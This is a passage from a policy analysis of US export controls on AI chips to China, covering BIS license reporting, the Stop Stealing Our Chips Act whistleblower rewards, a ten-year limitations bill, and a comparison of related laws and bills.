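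Beijing was also limiting purchases. In August it began granting import licenses case by case, and the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of the chips each company was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). A chip that BIS licenses for China can therefore end up in a third country because of a Chinese rule.

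At about $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the October quarter would be roughly 80,000 chips, or 9% of the total BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD. This seems inconsistent with the Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales. The annual report would not resolve the discrepancy, because the law requires BIS to list license applications, not shipments.

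### Checking the buyers against the law

The table lists the main known buyers. The chip totals for ByteDance and DiDi combine the Nvidia and AMD approvals that Mathur describes. The other totals are the committee's, as given in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Defense Department's list | On either BIS list the law counts |
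|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Since January 2025 | No |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not reported | No |
| DiDi | 99,780 | Not reported | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Since June 2026 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Since June 2026 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | Since June 2026 | No |

None of the six parent companies appears to have been on the Entity List or the Military End-User List when BIS approved the sales. BIS added no names to the Entity List during the period. The annual report would therefore have left out all six, which together account for about 522,000 chips, or 59% of the total. It is unclear how many of the remaining approvals the law would have covered.

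Adding the Defense Department's list to the law would bring only some of the approved chips into the report. Tencent was already on that list when BIS approved its chips. The Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026 but soon withdrew that version, then named them again in June, after the approvals. If the law covered companies on the list at the time of approval, the report would have included Tencent's 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total. Counting companies added later would raise that to 272,000 chips, or 31%, but would still leave out ByteDance and DiDi.

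The requirement that the buyer be located in a D:5 country creates another gap. On November 24, 2026, Commerce put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List. It also added six companies affiliated with Megaspeed in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Exporters now need a license to sell advanced chips to any of these companies. But Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are not in D:5, so BIS can leave the license applications out of its annual report.

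Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou and another 10,000 to Apex in Singapore. The Commerce Department could leave the Hangzhou application out of its report because Alibaba is not on either BIS list, and the Singapore application because of the buyer's location. It would have to include an application to sell ordinary office equipment to Huawei.

### The Huawei and SMIC figures of 2021

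Congress had Huawei and similar companies in mind because of an earlier disclosure. On October 21, 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the data BIS had sent McCaul on Huawei and SMIC, both of which were on the Entity List. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's, according to *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (Freifeld and Alper, 2021). BIS approved more than nine in ten applications for SMIC. It approved about two-thirds of those for Huawei (113 of 169), according to Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*.

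The totals were less alarming than they looked. Two-thirds of the licenses, 201 of 301, covered nonsensitive goods that needed a license only because the buyer was on the list. Commerce also said exporters use only about half of all licenses. If exporters sold half of the licensed $103 billion in goods, spread evenly over a license's usual four years, exports under these licenses would have been about $13 billion a year.

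A second release in 2023 covered all Chinese companies on the Entity List for the first three months of 2022. BIS had approved more than $23 billion in licenses and denied only 8%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies*. BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) gave several reasons not to read these figures as leniency, including that exporters mostly apply when they expect approval, because BIS publishes its review policies. It also noted that a listed company may be only an intermediary, not the final customer.

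BIS has a point, but the denial rate understates how many applications fail. According to the same BIS statement, officials return some applications without a decision, and the companies never refile them. These do not count as denials, so an 8% denial rate does not mean that BIS approved the other 92%. The aggregate data also omit license conditions, which may greatly reduce an approval's value to the buyer.

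The 2026 figures are easier to interpret because they give the number of units for one kind of product, all of it sensitive, whereas a dollar total can mix office supplies with chipmaking equipment. They also include the names of exporters and customers, while the committee described the earlier releases as aggregated data.

Public Law 119-34 would have covered nearly everything in the 2021 and 2023 releases, and it was a sensible response to those disputes. But four months after signing it, Trump allowed new sales to Chinese companies that the law mostly did not cover.

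### Whether publication changed policy

McCaul defended the 2021 release, saying it brought "concrete statistics" to a debate that had relied on rhetoric and anecdotes (quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Brings Transparency to Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*). Commerce called the data an "arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicizing licensing.

There is little sign that it changed licensing soon afterwards. McCaul became chairman more than a year later and still complained, in a letter the House Foreign Affairs Committee published, that BIS denied few, if any, licenses for Huawei. BIS wrote in March 2023 that it was reviewing applications for some well-known companies under policies set by earlier administrations.

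The 2026 release came too late to have caused the main changes around it. BIS had announced its data center rule days earlier, and Nvidia had already told investors that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The Entity List additions came five days after the release, but they followed an investigation that began in 2024. Publication may have helped the chip bills get into the final defense act, although the Nvidia affair was already pushing Congress to include them.

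The clearest result of the earlier disclosures is probably Public Law 119-34. Congress passed it amid concern that BIS was approving too many licenses for China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer*, and the committee's figures were the main public evidence for that concern. So far, publishing license data seems to have led to more reporting but changed few licensing decisions. Three releases are too few to be sure, and officials may become more careful if they expect committees to read every entry.

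### The burden on BIS and exporters

Compiling the report should not take much work. License applications already contain most of the required information, and BIS records its own decisions. At the rate in the 2021 data, Huawei's and SMIC's suppliers would file roughly 800 applications a year, less than 3% of the 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025. Suppliers to other listed companies would add to that number, but BIS could still produce the report largely from its licensing database.

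Extra caution could slow licensing. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer at Foley Hoag, told Export Compliance Daily to expect longer processing times for applications that will go in the report. He also expected more end-use checks from BIS, which is short of staff and losing experienced people. In a 2022 letter, McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio noted that BIS had only nine export control officers abroad, two of them in China. Licensing was already slower in 2025 than in 2023. Racco thought scrutiny from Congress might eventually help BIS get more money, which could shorten the wait.

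Exporters may decide not to apply at all. Racco advised companies to consider whether a sale is worth the attention it could bring from Congress, and Steptoe suggested they think carefully about what they write in their applications. Some of the abandoned sales would be harmless, since most of the 2021 licenses covered ordinary goods. BIS's approval rate would also become misleading, because it could rise if companies stopped filing doubtful applications, even if officials had become stricter.

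### Leaks and lawful publication

Racco also worried about a leak. He said a company could sue, but its reputation would have suffered by then. The reports give two committees exporters' names, customers and prices every year, and a competitor could learn a good deal from them.

Leaks can also come from outside Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 2021 press release *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November* accuses BIS, in its full title, of sharing the information with the media instead. Reuters had reported earlier that year on $87 billion of licenses for Huawei, months before the committee voted to publish anything.

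Lawful publication is probably the greater risk for chip companies. In 2026 anyone could read which Chinese companies Nvidia and AMD hoped to supply and how many chips BIS had approved for them. According to Goel, the committee cited the national interest exception. But its press release cites Mast's own authority and does not mention a vote, although the statute requires the full committee to decide.

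The law is less clear on whether a committee chair could publish the annual report without a decision by the full committee. Public Law 119-34 cites the part of section 1761(h) that keeps license data from the public, but the limit on disclosure by committees applies to information they receive on request. BIS must send the annual report without a request, so a chair who wanted to publish it could argue that the limit doesn't apply. Akin Gump reads the law as still requiring a decision by the full committee, which is probably what Congress intended.

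### Proposals for faster or broader reports

Congress might wait at least a year for an annual report to cover a license that BIS approves the day after a reporting year closes. AI OVERWATCH would require notice to Congress before BIS approves each advanced chip license for China. With quarterly reports, BIS could still act quickly in negotiations, and Congress would learn of approvals within months.

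McCaul asked for quarterly data in a 2020 letter, and in a 2022 letter he and Rubio asked for monthly reports of every SMIC decision until the company came off the Entity List. Congress chose annual reports in 2025. Quarterly reports alone would have added little about the H200, because the same definition of a buyer would have left out the same companies. Congress could fix both gaps by requiring the reports to cover every application to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is located. It could also require data on actual shipments, which would show whether a license had led to any sales.

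*H.R. 8284* would require Commerce to publish, within 90 days of enactment, the standards that licensing officers should use under a presumption of denial. The committees would see them at least a week before publication. This would partly address Banks and Warner's complaint about unexplained decisions, although Congress still wouldn't learn the reasons for the decision on a particular license.

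A June 2026 amendment by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, focuses on delays. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) says that Commerce "should" decide each application within 90 days, which sets an expectation but not a legal duty. If Commerce has not decided after 120 days, it would be legally required to tell the applicant why.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act, which aims to strengthen controls on advanced technology and make license reviews more efficient. Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced it in the Senate, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026). BIS will have to split the same staff between those two aims unless Congress also pays for more licensing officers.

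## The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act: paying whistleblowers

Smugglers don't apply for licenses, so BIS's annual licensing reports to Congress contain little about them. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, someone who reported an illegal export could receive 10% to 30% of any fine collected as a result. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner introduced the bill, S. 1473, in April 2025, and the Senate passed it in May 2026. Despite its title, the bill covers every item BIS controls under ECRA.

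### What BIS can't see

BIS had $191 million for licensing and enforcement in fiscal 2025. At the time, a single officer handled investigations and inspections for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025). That region includes Malaysia and Singapore, which appear in many of the known smuggling cases. Congress increased BIS's funding by 23% to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, and BIS plans to hire more agents, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. Grunewald works for IAPS and both pieces argue for the bill, so their predictions deserve more caution than their account of the problem.

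Even when investigators find a diverted chip, they may struggle to show that the seller was at fault. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules willfully. The standard for civil fines is lower, but BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose them without evidence that the company knew about the violation. Some rules, such as BIS's November 2026 data center rule, apply only to exporters who know certain facts. Shipping records can show that servers went to Malaysia, but not whether the sales team knew the buyer was a front. An employee who has read the team's emails may be able to tell investigators.

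The most damaging known failure involved Huawei. IAPS estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC through front companies, enough for over a million of its Ascend 910C processors. One front was the Chinese company Sophgo, according to a letter from Representative John Moolenaar quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Sophgo placed its orders in 2023 and 2024.

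A research firm, not BIS, discovered the scheme. TechInsights, which takes chips apart, found that a Huawei processor appeared to have come from TSMC's factories. It told TSMC, which reported the violation to US authorities. By then, TSMC had shipped millions of dies. BIS later required chip factories to presume that advanced chips are controlled unless an exemption applies, which makes it harder for a customer to lie about what it is ordering.

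A tip from someone at Sophgo in 2023 might have stopped most of those shipments. It is less clear whether the bill would have rewarded anyone at TechInsights. It pays only individuals, and only for information that BIS doesn't already have, so the firm's analysts would have had to tell BIS before TSMC did.

### Who could collect

The version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that the US Senate passed in May 2026 lets people of any nationality claim a reward. It excludes federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on any of three government blacklists, including the Entity List. The blacklist exclusion applies only to people the lists name, so a Huawei engineer could still collect a reward even though Huawei is on the Entity List.

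The whistleblower must provide "original information", which has to meet four conditions:

- It comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis.
- BIS does not know it from any other source.
- It does not come solely from news reports, court hearings or government investigations, unless the whistleblower was their source.
- The person volunteers it before any official asks.

The program is open to outsiders as well as employees because analysis counts. A researcher who spotted restricted chips in customs records could qualify by telling BIS before publishing the finding.

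The bill generally bars rewards to people who learned of a violation through compliance or internal audit work, or through certain work at accounting firms. Without that rule, a compliance officer could earn more by reporting a problem to BIS than by fixing it. The officer can still qualify for a reward if they have told the company's audit committee, a senior legal or compliance official, or a supervisor, and 120 days have passed. They can also qualify if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation, or that BIS needed the information to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm".

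The financial harm exception seems to come from securities law. It fits export controls badly because selling chips to a Chinese military laboratory harms national security but may earn the seller a profit. A compliance officer who discovered such a shipment might therefore have to wait four months or lose the reward.

The same three exceptions apply to information obtained by breaking criminal law. IAPS suggests this is too generous. Read literally, the bill could allow an award to someone who hacked into a company's files, reported what they contained to its chief legal officer and waited 120 days.

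Some of the Senate's changes to the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), the bill as introduced, relaxed the demands on BIS:

| Provision | As introduced, April 2025 | As passed, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklists that exclude a person | Treasury sanctions list | That list, the Entity List and BIS's Denied Persons List |
| Time to finish an investigation | 180 days, unless particularly complex | "A reasonable amount of time" |
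| Updates to the whistleblower | At least every 30 days | At least every 90 days |
| What BIS may leave out of an update | Anything that could compromise an investigation | The same, including whether an investigation exists |
| Results the program is meant to reward | Fines | Fines and forfeited property |
| Money left in the fund at year's end | All goes to the Treasury | BIS keeps enough for outstanding awards |

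In both versions, BIS has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and must open a formal investigation if it is. The Senate changed the interval between updates to 90 days, but *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, still gives it as 30.

The longer intervals will make BIS's work easier, but they make the reward less attractive to whistleblowers. Grunewald notes that slow decisions have made other reward programs less effective, because few people will risk a career for money that may arrive a decade later. Under the Senate bill, a whistleblower could wait years while receiving quarterly messages that contain almost no information.

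### How much a tip would be worth

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so the largest rewards could be enormous. In April 2023, Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay BIS $300 million for shipping more than 7.4 million drives to Huawei without licenses. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion. If a whistleblower's information had led to that fine, the award would have been:

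- at least 10% × $300 million = $30 million
- at most 30% × $300 million = $90 million

The whistleblower would have received the award in installments, because the bill bases awards on money that the government has collected, and Seagate agreed to pay $15 million a quarter for five years. Each payment would have supported an award of $1.5 million to $4.5 million.

A Seagate employee would also have had to act early. In October 2021, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report accusing the company of likely violating the rule on Huawei, and anyone who contacted BIS after that would have needed to provide new information.

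The table compares Seagate with two hypothetical cases. In the first, TSMC pays a $1 billion fine over the Huawei dies. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty above that amount. In the second, a small reseller illegally ships $100 million of chips but has only $500,000 in assets that US authorities can reach.

| Case | Fine | Amount collected | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $300 million | $300 million, if paid in full | $30 million to $90 million |
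| TSMC, if fined | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million to $300 million |
| Small reseller | Up to $200 million | $500,000 | $50,000 to $150,000 |

The Senate bill sets no minimum fine for an award. The House bill, H.R. 6322, as introduced, would pay whistleblowers only if the government collected more than $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Under that version, the person who reported the small reseller would get nothing. A minimum would spare BIS from processing claims over trivial fines, but it would deny awards for reporting some serious diversions by companies with few assets.

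None of these awards is guaranteed. Under both versions of S. 1473, the secretary of commerce "may" pay, while the law behind the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower program requires payment to anyone who qualifies. S. 1473 also provides no appeal if the secretary refuses, although SEC whistleblowers can appeal a refusal to a federal court. A rule or a public commitment from BIS to pay every eligible claim would help, but a later secretary could withdraw it.

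Awards also depend on the administration's willingness to fine anyone. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with Beijing could investigate a tip and then decline to impose a fine, leaving the whistleblower with no award. This is a realistic worry given reports that Howard Lutnick held up a crackdown on diversion in 2026.

The Senate left a gap when it added forfeiture, the seizure of property involved in a violation, to the bill. The program's stated purpose is now to reward tips that lead to fines or forfeiture, but the clauses on eligibility and payment still mention only fines. Suppose a warehouse worker reports $50 million of chips bound for Shenzhen and agents seize the chips before they ship. If nobody pays a fine, the bill provides no way to calculate an award. This would discourage early tips, which are the most useful because they can stop chips from reaching China.

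### Anonymity and retaliation

Whistleblowers could report anonymously, directly or through a lawyer. BIS could require a name before paying an award, and the whistleblower would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury. Commerce would have to keep the person's identity confidential unless a defendant is entitled to it in a public proceeding. It could also share the information with other agencies and foreign police, so whistleblowers would still have some reason for concern.

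An employer could not fire, demote, threaten or harass a whistleblower for a lawful report. An employee could sue in federal court for reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. The deadline would be six years after the retaliation or three years after the employee learned the relevant facts. The bill doesn't specify whether the earlier or later date applies, but no one could sue after ten years.

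This protection may not cover employees who report only to their managers. The bill forbids retaliation for reports to an employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the secretary of commerce. The Supreme Court interpreted very similar wording in a securities law in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Digital Realty had fired Paul Somers after he complained to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Court held unanimously that the law protected only people who had reported to the SEC. A court could easily read S. 1473 the same way, so a careful lawyer would advise an employee to report to BIS before telling a manager.

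### Where the money would come from

The bill would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund in the Treasury. The fund would pay awards first, then the costs of reviewing tips and running the program. If the fund had paid all outstanding awards, BIS could spend the rest on enforcement. Any money left at the end of the year would go to the Treasury's general fund.

Supporters say this design needs no new appropriations. Grunewald argues that the penalties BIS already collects should be enough to establish the program within a year or two. Median annual penalties have been $13 million since 1996, adjusted for inflation, or $29 million since 2011 by IAPS's count. Both figures include criminal penalties.

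Under the Senate text, the fund would receive only fines from cases that began because of a whistleblower's information or depended on it. A $300 million penalty in a case without a whistleblower's tip would add nothing to the fund. BIS would have to pay for the program from its existing budget until the first fine from a tip arrived. A tip could easily take two years to produce a fine, so the program would initially compete with ordinary investigations for money.

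The bill also leaves unclear where criminal fines would go. The new fund can't receive money that belongs in the Crime Victims Fund, which normally collects federal criminal fines. But the bill also amends the law on the Crime Victims Fund to exclude money that belongs in the new fund. IAPS thought the bill as introduced might give the new fund only civil penalties from BIS, and recommended adding criminal fines.

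Letting BIS keep some of the money for enforcement could also lead officials to pursue unjust penalties to raise revenue, IAPS warns. It wants to limit the fund to awards and the program's own costs, but the Senate did not make that change. The risk seems modest because awards come first and BIS can't save a surplus from year to year, but Congress could remove it by deleting one clause.

### Channels that already exist

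Anyone can already report a suspected violation to BIS through its website or hotline, and people sometimes report without a reward. In early 2025, for example, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip. A new program would pay some people who would have come forward anyway.

Two other federal programs offer whistleblowers money. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people with tips about export violations to use its program. The Justice Department's Criminal Division started a pilot program in August 2024 that pays whistleblowers a share of the assets forfeited in certain corporate crime cases.

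| Channel | Possible reward | Main gap for chip cases |
|---|---|---|
| BIS tip line | None | Insiders take the risk for nothing |
| FinCEN | 10% to 30% of penalties, in cases over $1 million | A civil fine from BIS alone doesn't count |
| Justice Department pilot | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, in cases over $1 million | No payment unless there is a forfeiture |
| S. 1473 | 10% to 30% of ECRA fines | No clear payment for forfeiture alone |

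FinCEN's program can cover some export violations related to sanctions or money laundering, but only if the Treasury or Justice Department takes action. A Seagate employee who reported the shipments to Huawei would probably have received nothing from FinCEN, because BIS handled the case and imposed the penalty. The Justice Department's program could apply to a criminal smuggling case, though its eligible subjects are mainly matters such as sanctions offenses and customs fraud.

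Grunewald also suggests letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty, as they can under the False Claims Act, a law on fraud against the government. Such suits produced about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that act in 2022. Letting citizens sue over export violations would help when BIS was unwilling to act, but the suits could also disrupt negotiations with a foreign government. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that suits of this kind are unconstitutional, and the government asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

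### What the SEC program has achieved

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. For example, insiders at Merrill Lynch, a brokerage, reported that the company was using accounting tricks to take billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million in 2016. Two years later the SEC awarded three whistleblowers $83 million, or 20% of that amount.

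By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion. Each award must be between 10% and 30% of the money collected, so Grunewald calculates that whistleblowers had helped the SEC collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS puts the figure at over $6 billion in the past decade. The SEC would have caught some of those companies without help, so neither total measures what the program added.

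Few tips lead to awards. The SEC received roughly 108,000 tips from the program's start in 2011 through September 2024, according to its annual reports, while 444 people received awards. That is about one person for every 240 tips, although some cases were still open. In fiscal 2024, the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people.

Research on fraud gives a better idea of whether rewards bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC exposed 7%.

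They then compared health care with other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, so an employee who reports fraud can sue under the False Claims Act and keep part of the recovery. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. The financial reward is a plausible explanation, but the study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, and billing fraud may be easier for employees to notice. The economists also found that most of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

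Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied deterrence in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Before 2010, some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Berger and Lee compared them with companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards by Dodd-Frank, and estimated that the law reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22% relative to the others. This comparison accounts for national changes that affected both groups, such as the recovery from the financial crisis. The main weakness is that nobody can count undetected frauds, so the result depends on how well the researchers could estimate fraud from other data.

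These studies make it fairly likely that rewards expose and deter some misconduct at large public companies. The findings are most relevant to chip designers, server makers and major distributors, which have many employees, substantial assets and a reputation to protect. None of the studies tested rewards on a smuggling network.

BIS would also have much less money for awards than the SEC. If tips had led to every penalty in a median year since 2011, BIS awards would have totaled $2.9 million to $8.7 million, compared with the roughly $255 million the SEC awarded in fiscal 2024. A few very large cases would therefore determine whether potential whistleblowers took the BIS program seriously.

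### Witnesses in China

The most valuable witnesses may be in China, where diverted chips end up. SEC whistleblowers have come from more than 130 countries, so foreigners respond to American rewards. But access to AI chips is plainly a sensitive matter for Beijing, while accounting fraud at an American company rarely is. China's Data Security Law requires people to get official approval before giving foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in the country. A data center technician in Shenzhen who sent BIS an inventory of Nvidia servers could go to prison.

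The promise of confidentiality would protect that technician less than it would protect an employee in Texas. Only a few people may know where the servers came from, so the content of a tip could reveal its author. The technician would also find it difficult to collect several million dollars from the US Treasury without attracting notice. The program will probably work better for people who have left China, or who work for intermediaries in places like Singapore and Taiwan.

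American protection against retaliation may not reach whistleblowers abroad. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), a Taiwanese compliance officer at the German company's Chinese subsidiary claimed that it had fired him for reporting corrupt payments. A federal appeals court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation did not apply outside the United States. S. 1473 explicitly offers awards to foreigners but doesn't extend its retaliation clause abroad, so a technician in Malaysia may have to rely on Malaysian law.

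### Companies that cannot pay

A smuggler who sets up a company for one shipment can close it afterwards. BIS may fine the company, but it will have trouble collecting in a country whose government doesn't want to help, and there may be little left to collect. The bill would therefore offer an insider at such a company a small award or none, no matter how many chips the tip exposed.

Grunewald and IAPS both acknowledge this problem but reply that server makers and distributors are often large US companies, and that many foreign companies have assets or business in the United States. Grunewald gives the example of Supermicro, a California server maker. Hindenburg Research, a short seller that profits when a company's share price falls, alleged that Supermicro had supplied a distributor in Russia despite sanctions. TSMC also has too much American business to ignore a BIS fine.

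This is a good reply for cases where a large supplier broke the law. But if a reseller in Malaysia deceived the supplier, the company that can pay a fine may have done nothing wrong. The bill gives people more incentive to report large solvent companies than to report the shell companies that often do the smuggling. Congress could correct this by paying fixed awards for information that leads agents to seize chips or stop a shipment, even when BIS collects no fine.

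### Too many tips

BIS would have to review every report within 60 days and formally investigate each credible one. If it received only 5% as many reports as the SEC did in 2024, it would get about 1,250 a year, or 24 a week. Because of the duty to investigate, officials could also less easily set aside a credible but minor tip to concentrate on a shipment of 10,000 chips.

To discourage weak reports, the bill would let BIS ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and a false statement in a claim for an award could lead to a perjury charge. IAPS argues that insiders would provide more and better leads, with documents and context that save investigators time. BIS would likely receive both weak reports and better leads, so how well the program works will depend on whether BIS hires enough people to sort them quickly.

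Critics of reward programs also fear that people will stage violations to collect money. Grunewald answers that conspirators would lose money overall, because the award is only part of the fine. An employee could profit by luring an employer into an illegal sale, since the employer would pay the fine, but Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful programs.

Congress could borrow another safeguard from the SEC program, which denies awards to people convicted of a crime related to the case. S. 1473 has no such rule. There is an argument for paying minor participants, since smugglers sometimes make excellent witnesses, but the bill would also let the secretary pay a scheme's organizer.

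### Internal compliance and self-disclosure

Companies worry that employees will go straight to the government. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring, since three-quarters of its whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report internally. Chip companies have internal channels too. The Semiconductor Industry Association has said that its members let employees report illegal diversion anonymously, but it has not specified which companies do.

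Those channels are worth protecting. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at over 900 American public companies and found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Companies that listen to employees may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

S. 1473 gives employees less reason to report internally than the SEC program does. The SEC can pay someone who warned an employer first, even if the company then reports itself. Under S. 1473, the same employee could lose the award because BIS would already have the information from another source.

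Suppose an engineer at a server maker tells the legal department that a customer in Thailand is a front for a Chinese university. The company investigates for two months and then discloses the sale to BIS, which normally reduces penalties for companies that come forward. The engineer then contacts BIS but has nothing new to offer, and so receives no award despite having noticed the problem. A colleague who had gone straight to BIS could have received millions.

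Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that treats an employee's report to BIS as made on the date of their internal report, provided they contact BIS within a few months. The SEC allows 120 days.

The effect on companies' own disclosures is harder to predict. A company that fears being reported by an employee has a stronger reason to confess first and earn a lower penalty, which would give BIS information sooner. But lawyers might restrict who can see sensitive sales records, making violations harder for employees to notice. IAPS accepts that compliance costs could rise and takes the SEC program's record as evidence that businesses can bear them.

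### Ten years to bring a case

BIS and prosecutors generally have five years to start an export control case. H.R. 8202 would give them ten. Representatives Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2026. It covers both civil and criminal cases, according to *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026), from Mackenzie's office. Congress made the same change for sanctions violations in 2024.

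A longer period would make old tips more valuable. If an employee first revealed in October 2026 that a company had made an illegal sale in September 2021, BIS would be a month too late. With ten years, it would have until September 2031. For TSMC's shipments to Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, the deadlines would move from 2028–2029 to 2033–2034.

Five more years would particularly help with employees who speak only after changing jobs. It would also give investigators time to get records from foreign governments. But exporters would probably have to keep records for longer, witnesses would forget more, and BIS would have less reason to hurry. That would be bad for whistleblowers, since the Senate has already removed the 180-day target for investigations from S. 1473.

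The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8202 44 to 0, according to The Lobby's *H.R. 8202*. In June, Mackenzie proposed adding the ten-year period to the House defense bill, in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee. Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Warner introduced a Senate counterpart, S. 5380, on August 7. The US Senate's *ECRA Statute of Limitations Extension* (2026) specifies that BIS starts a case when it issues a charging letter, its formal accusation. BIS would therefore have to issue the letter within ten years but could take longer to finish the case.

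### The House and the final defense act

Rewards for whistleblowers have broad support in Congress. In July 2025, Senate appropriators asked Commerce for a report outlining a reward and protection program at BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Representatives Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 6322 that November. Its early cosponsors included the leaders of both parties on the House committee on China, according to Kean's office in *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025).

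The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended H.R. 6322 by 43 to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed S. 1473 by unanimous consent on May 20. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk, so leaders could bring it to the floor without sending it to a committee. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no later action.

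In June, Kean also offered an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, that would add the whistleblower program to the defense bill. Johnson proposed a similar program for weapons exports in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*.

It is unclear whether the final defense act includes the BIS program. Neither The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) in November nor Eastland in December listed it among the package's chip bills, but negotiators could have put it elsewhere in the very long text.

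If they left it out, the House could still pass S. 1473 as it stands and send it to Trump, but only before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. After that, Rounds and Warner would have to reintroduce the bill and get it through both chambers.

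## Flexibility for diplomacy and durability of controls, compared across the laws and bills

If Congress passed only the whistleblower bill, Trump could still license any chip for China, which a statutory ban would prevent. The table compares how much each measure restricts a president. It uses S. 4456 for AI OVERWATCH, the House committee text for the MATCH Act and the June amendment for the Chip Security Act, because negotiators had not released the defense act's final wording by December 4.

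| Measure | What it fixes | Who can change it, and how fast | Expiry or waiver | What the president gives up in a negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rules today | Nothing | BIS, in a day | None needed | Nothing |
| Computers (1997) | Notices and checks for fast computers | President could raise the speed limit after 60 to 180 days | Neither | Very little |
| Satellites (1998) | Munitions status for every satellite | Congress only; repeal took until 2013 | Neither | Easier terms for any buyer, including allies |
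| Huawei (2019) | Huawei's place on the Entity List | Commerce secretary, after certifying four conditions | Certification works like a waiver | A quick delisting, though not licenses |
| AI OVERWATCH | Ban on the strongest chips; notice for others | BIS, from 24 months after a strategy reaches Congress | Neither | Blackwell chips for at least two years; speed on the H200 |
| MATCH Act | Limits on tools; a deadline for allies | Officials, for allies that match US rules; otherwise Congress | Expires after five years | Routine tool sales to China; partial deals with allies |
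| Chip Security Act | A duty to verify where chips are | Commerce picks the method | Waiver after 30 days' notice | Almost nothing |
| Public Law 119-34 | A yearly report on some licenses | Congress only | Neither | Some secrecy |
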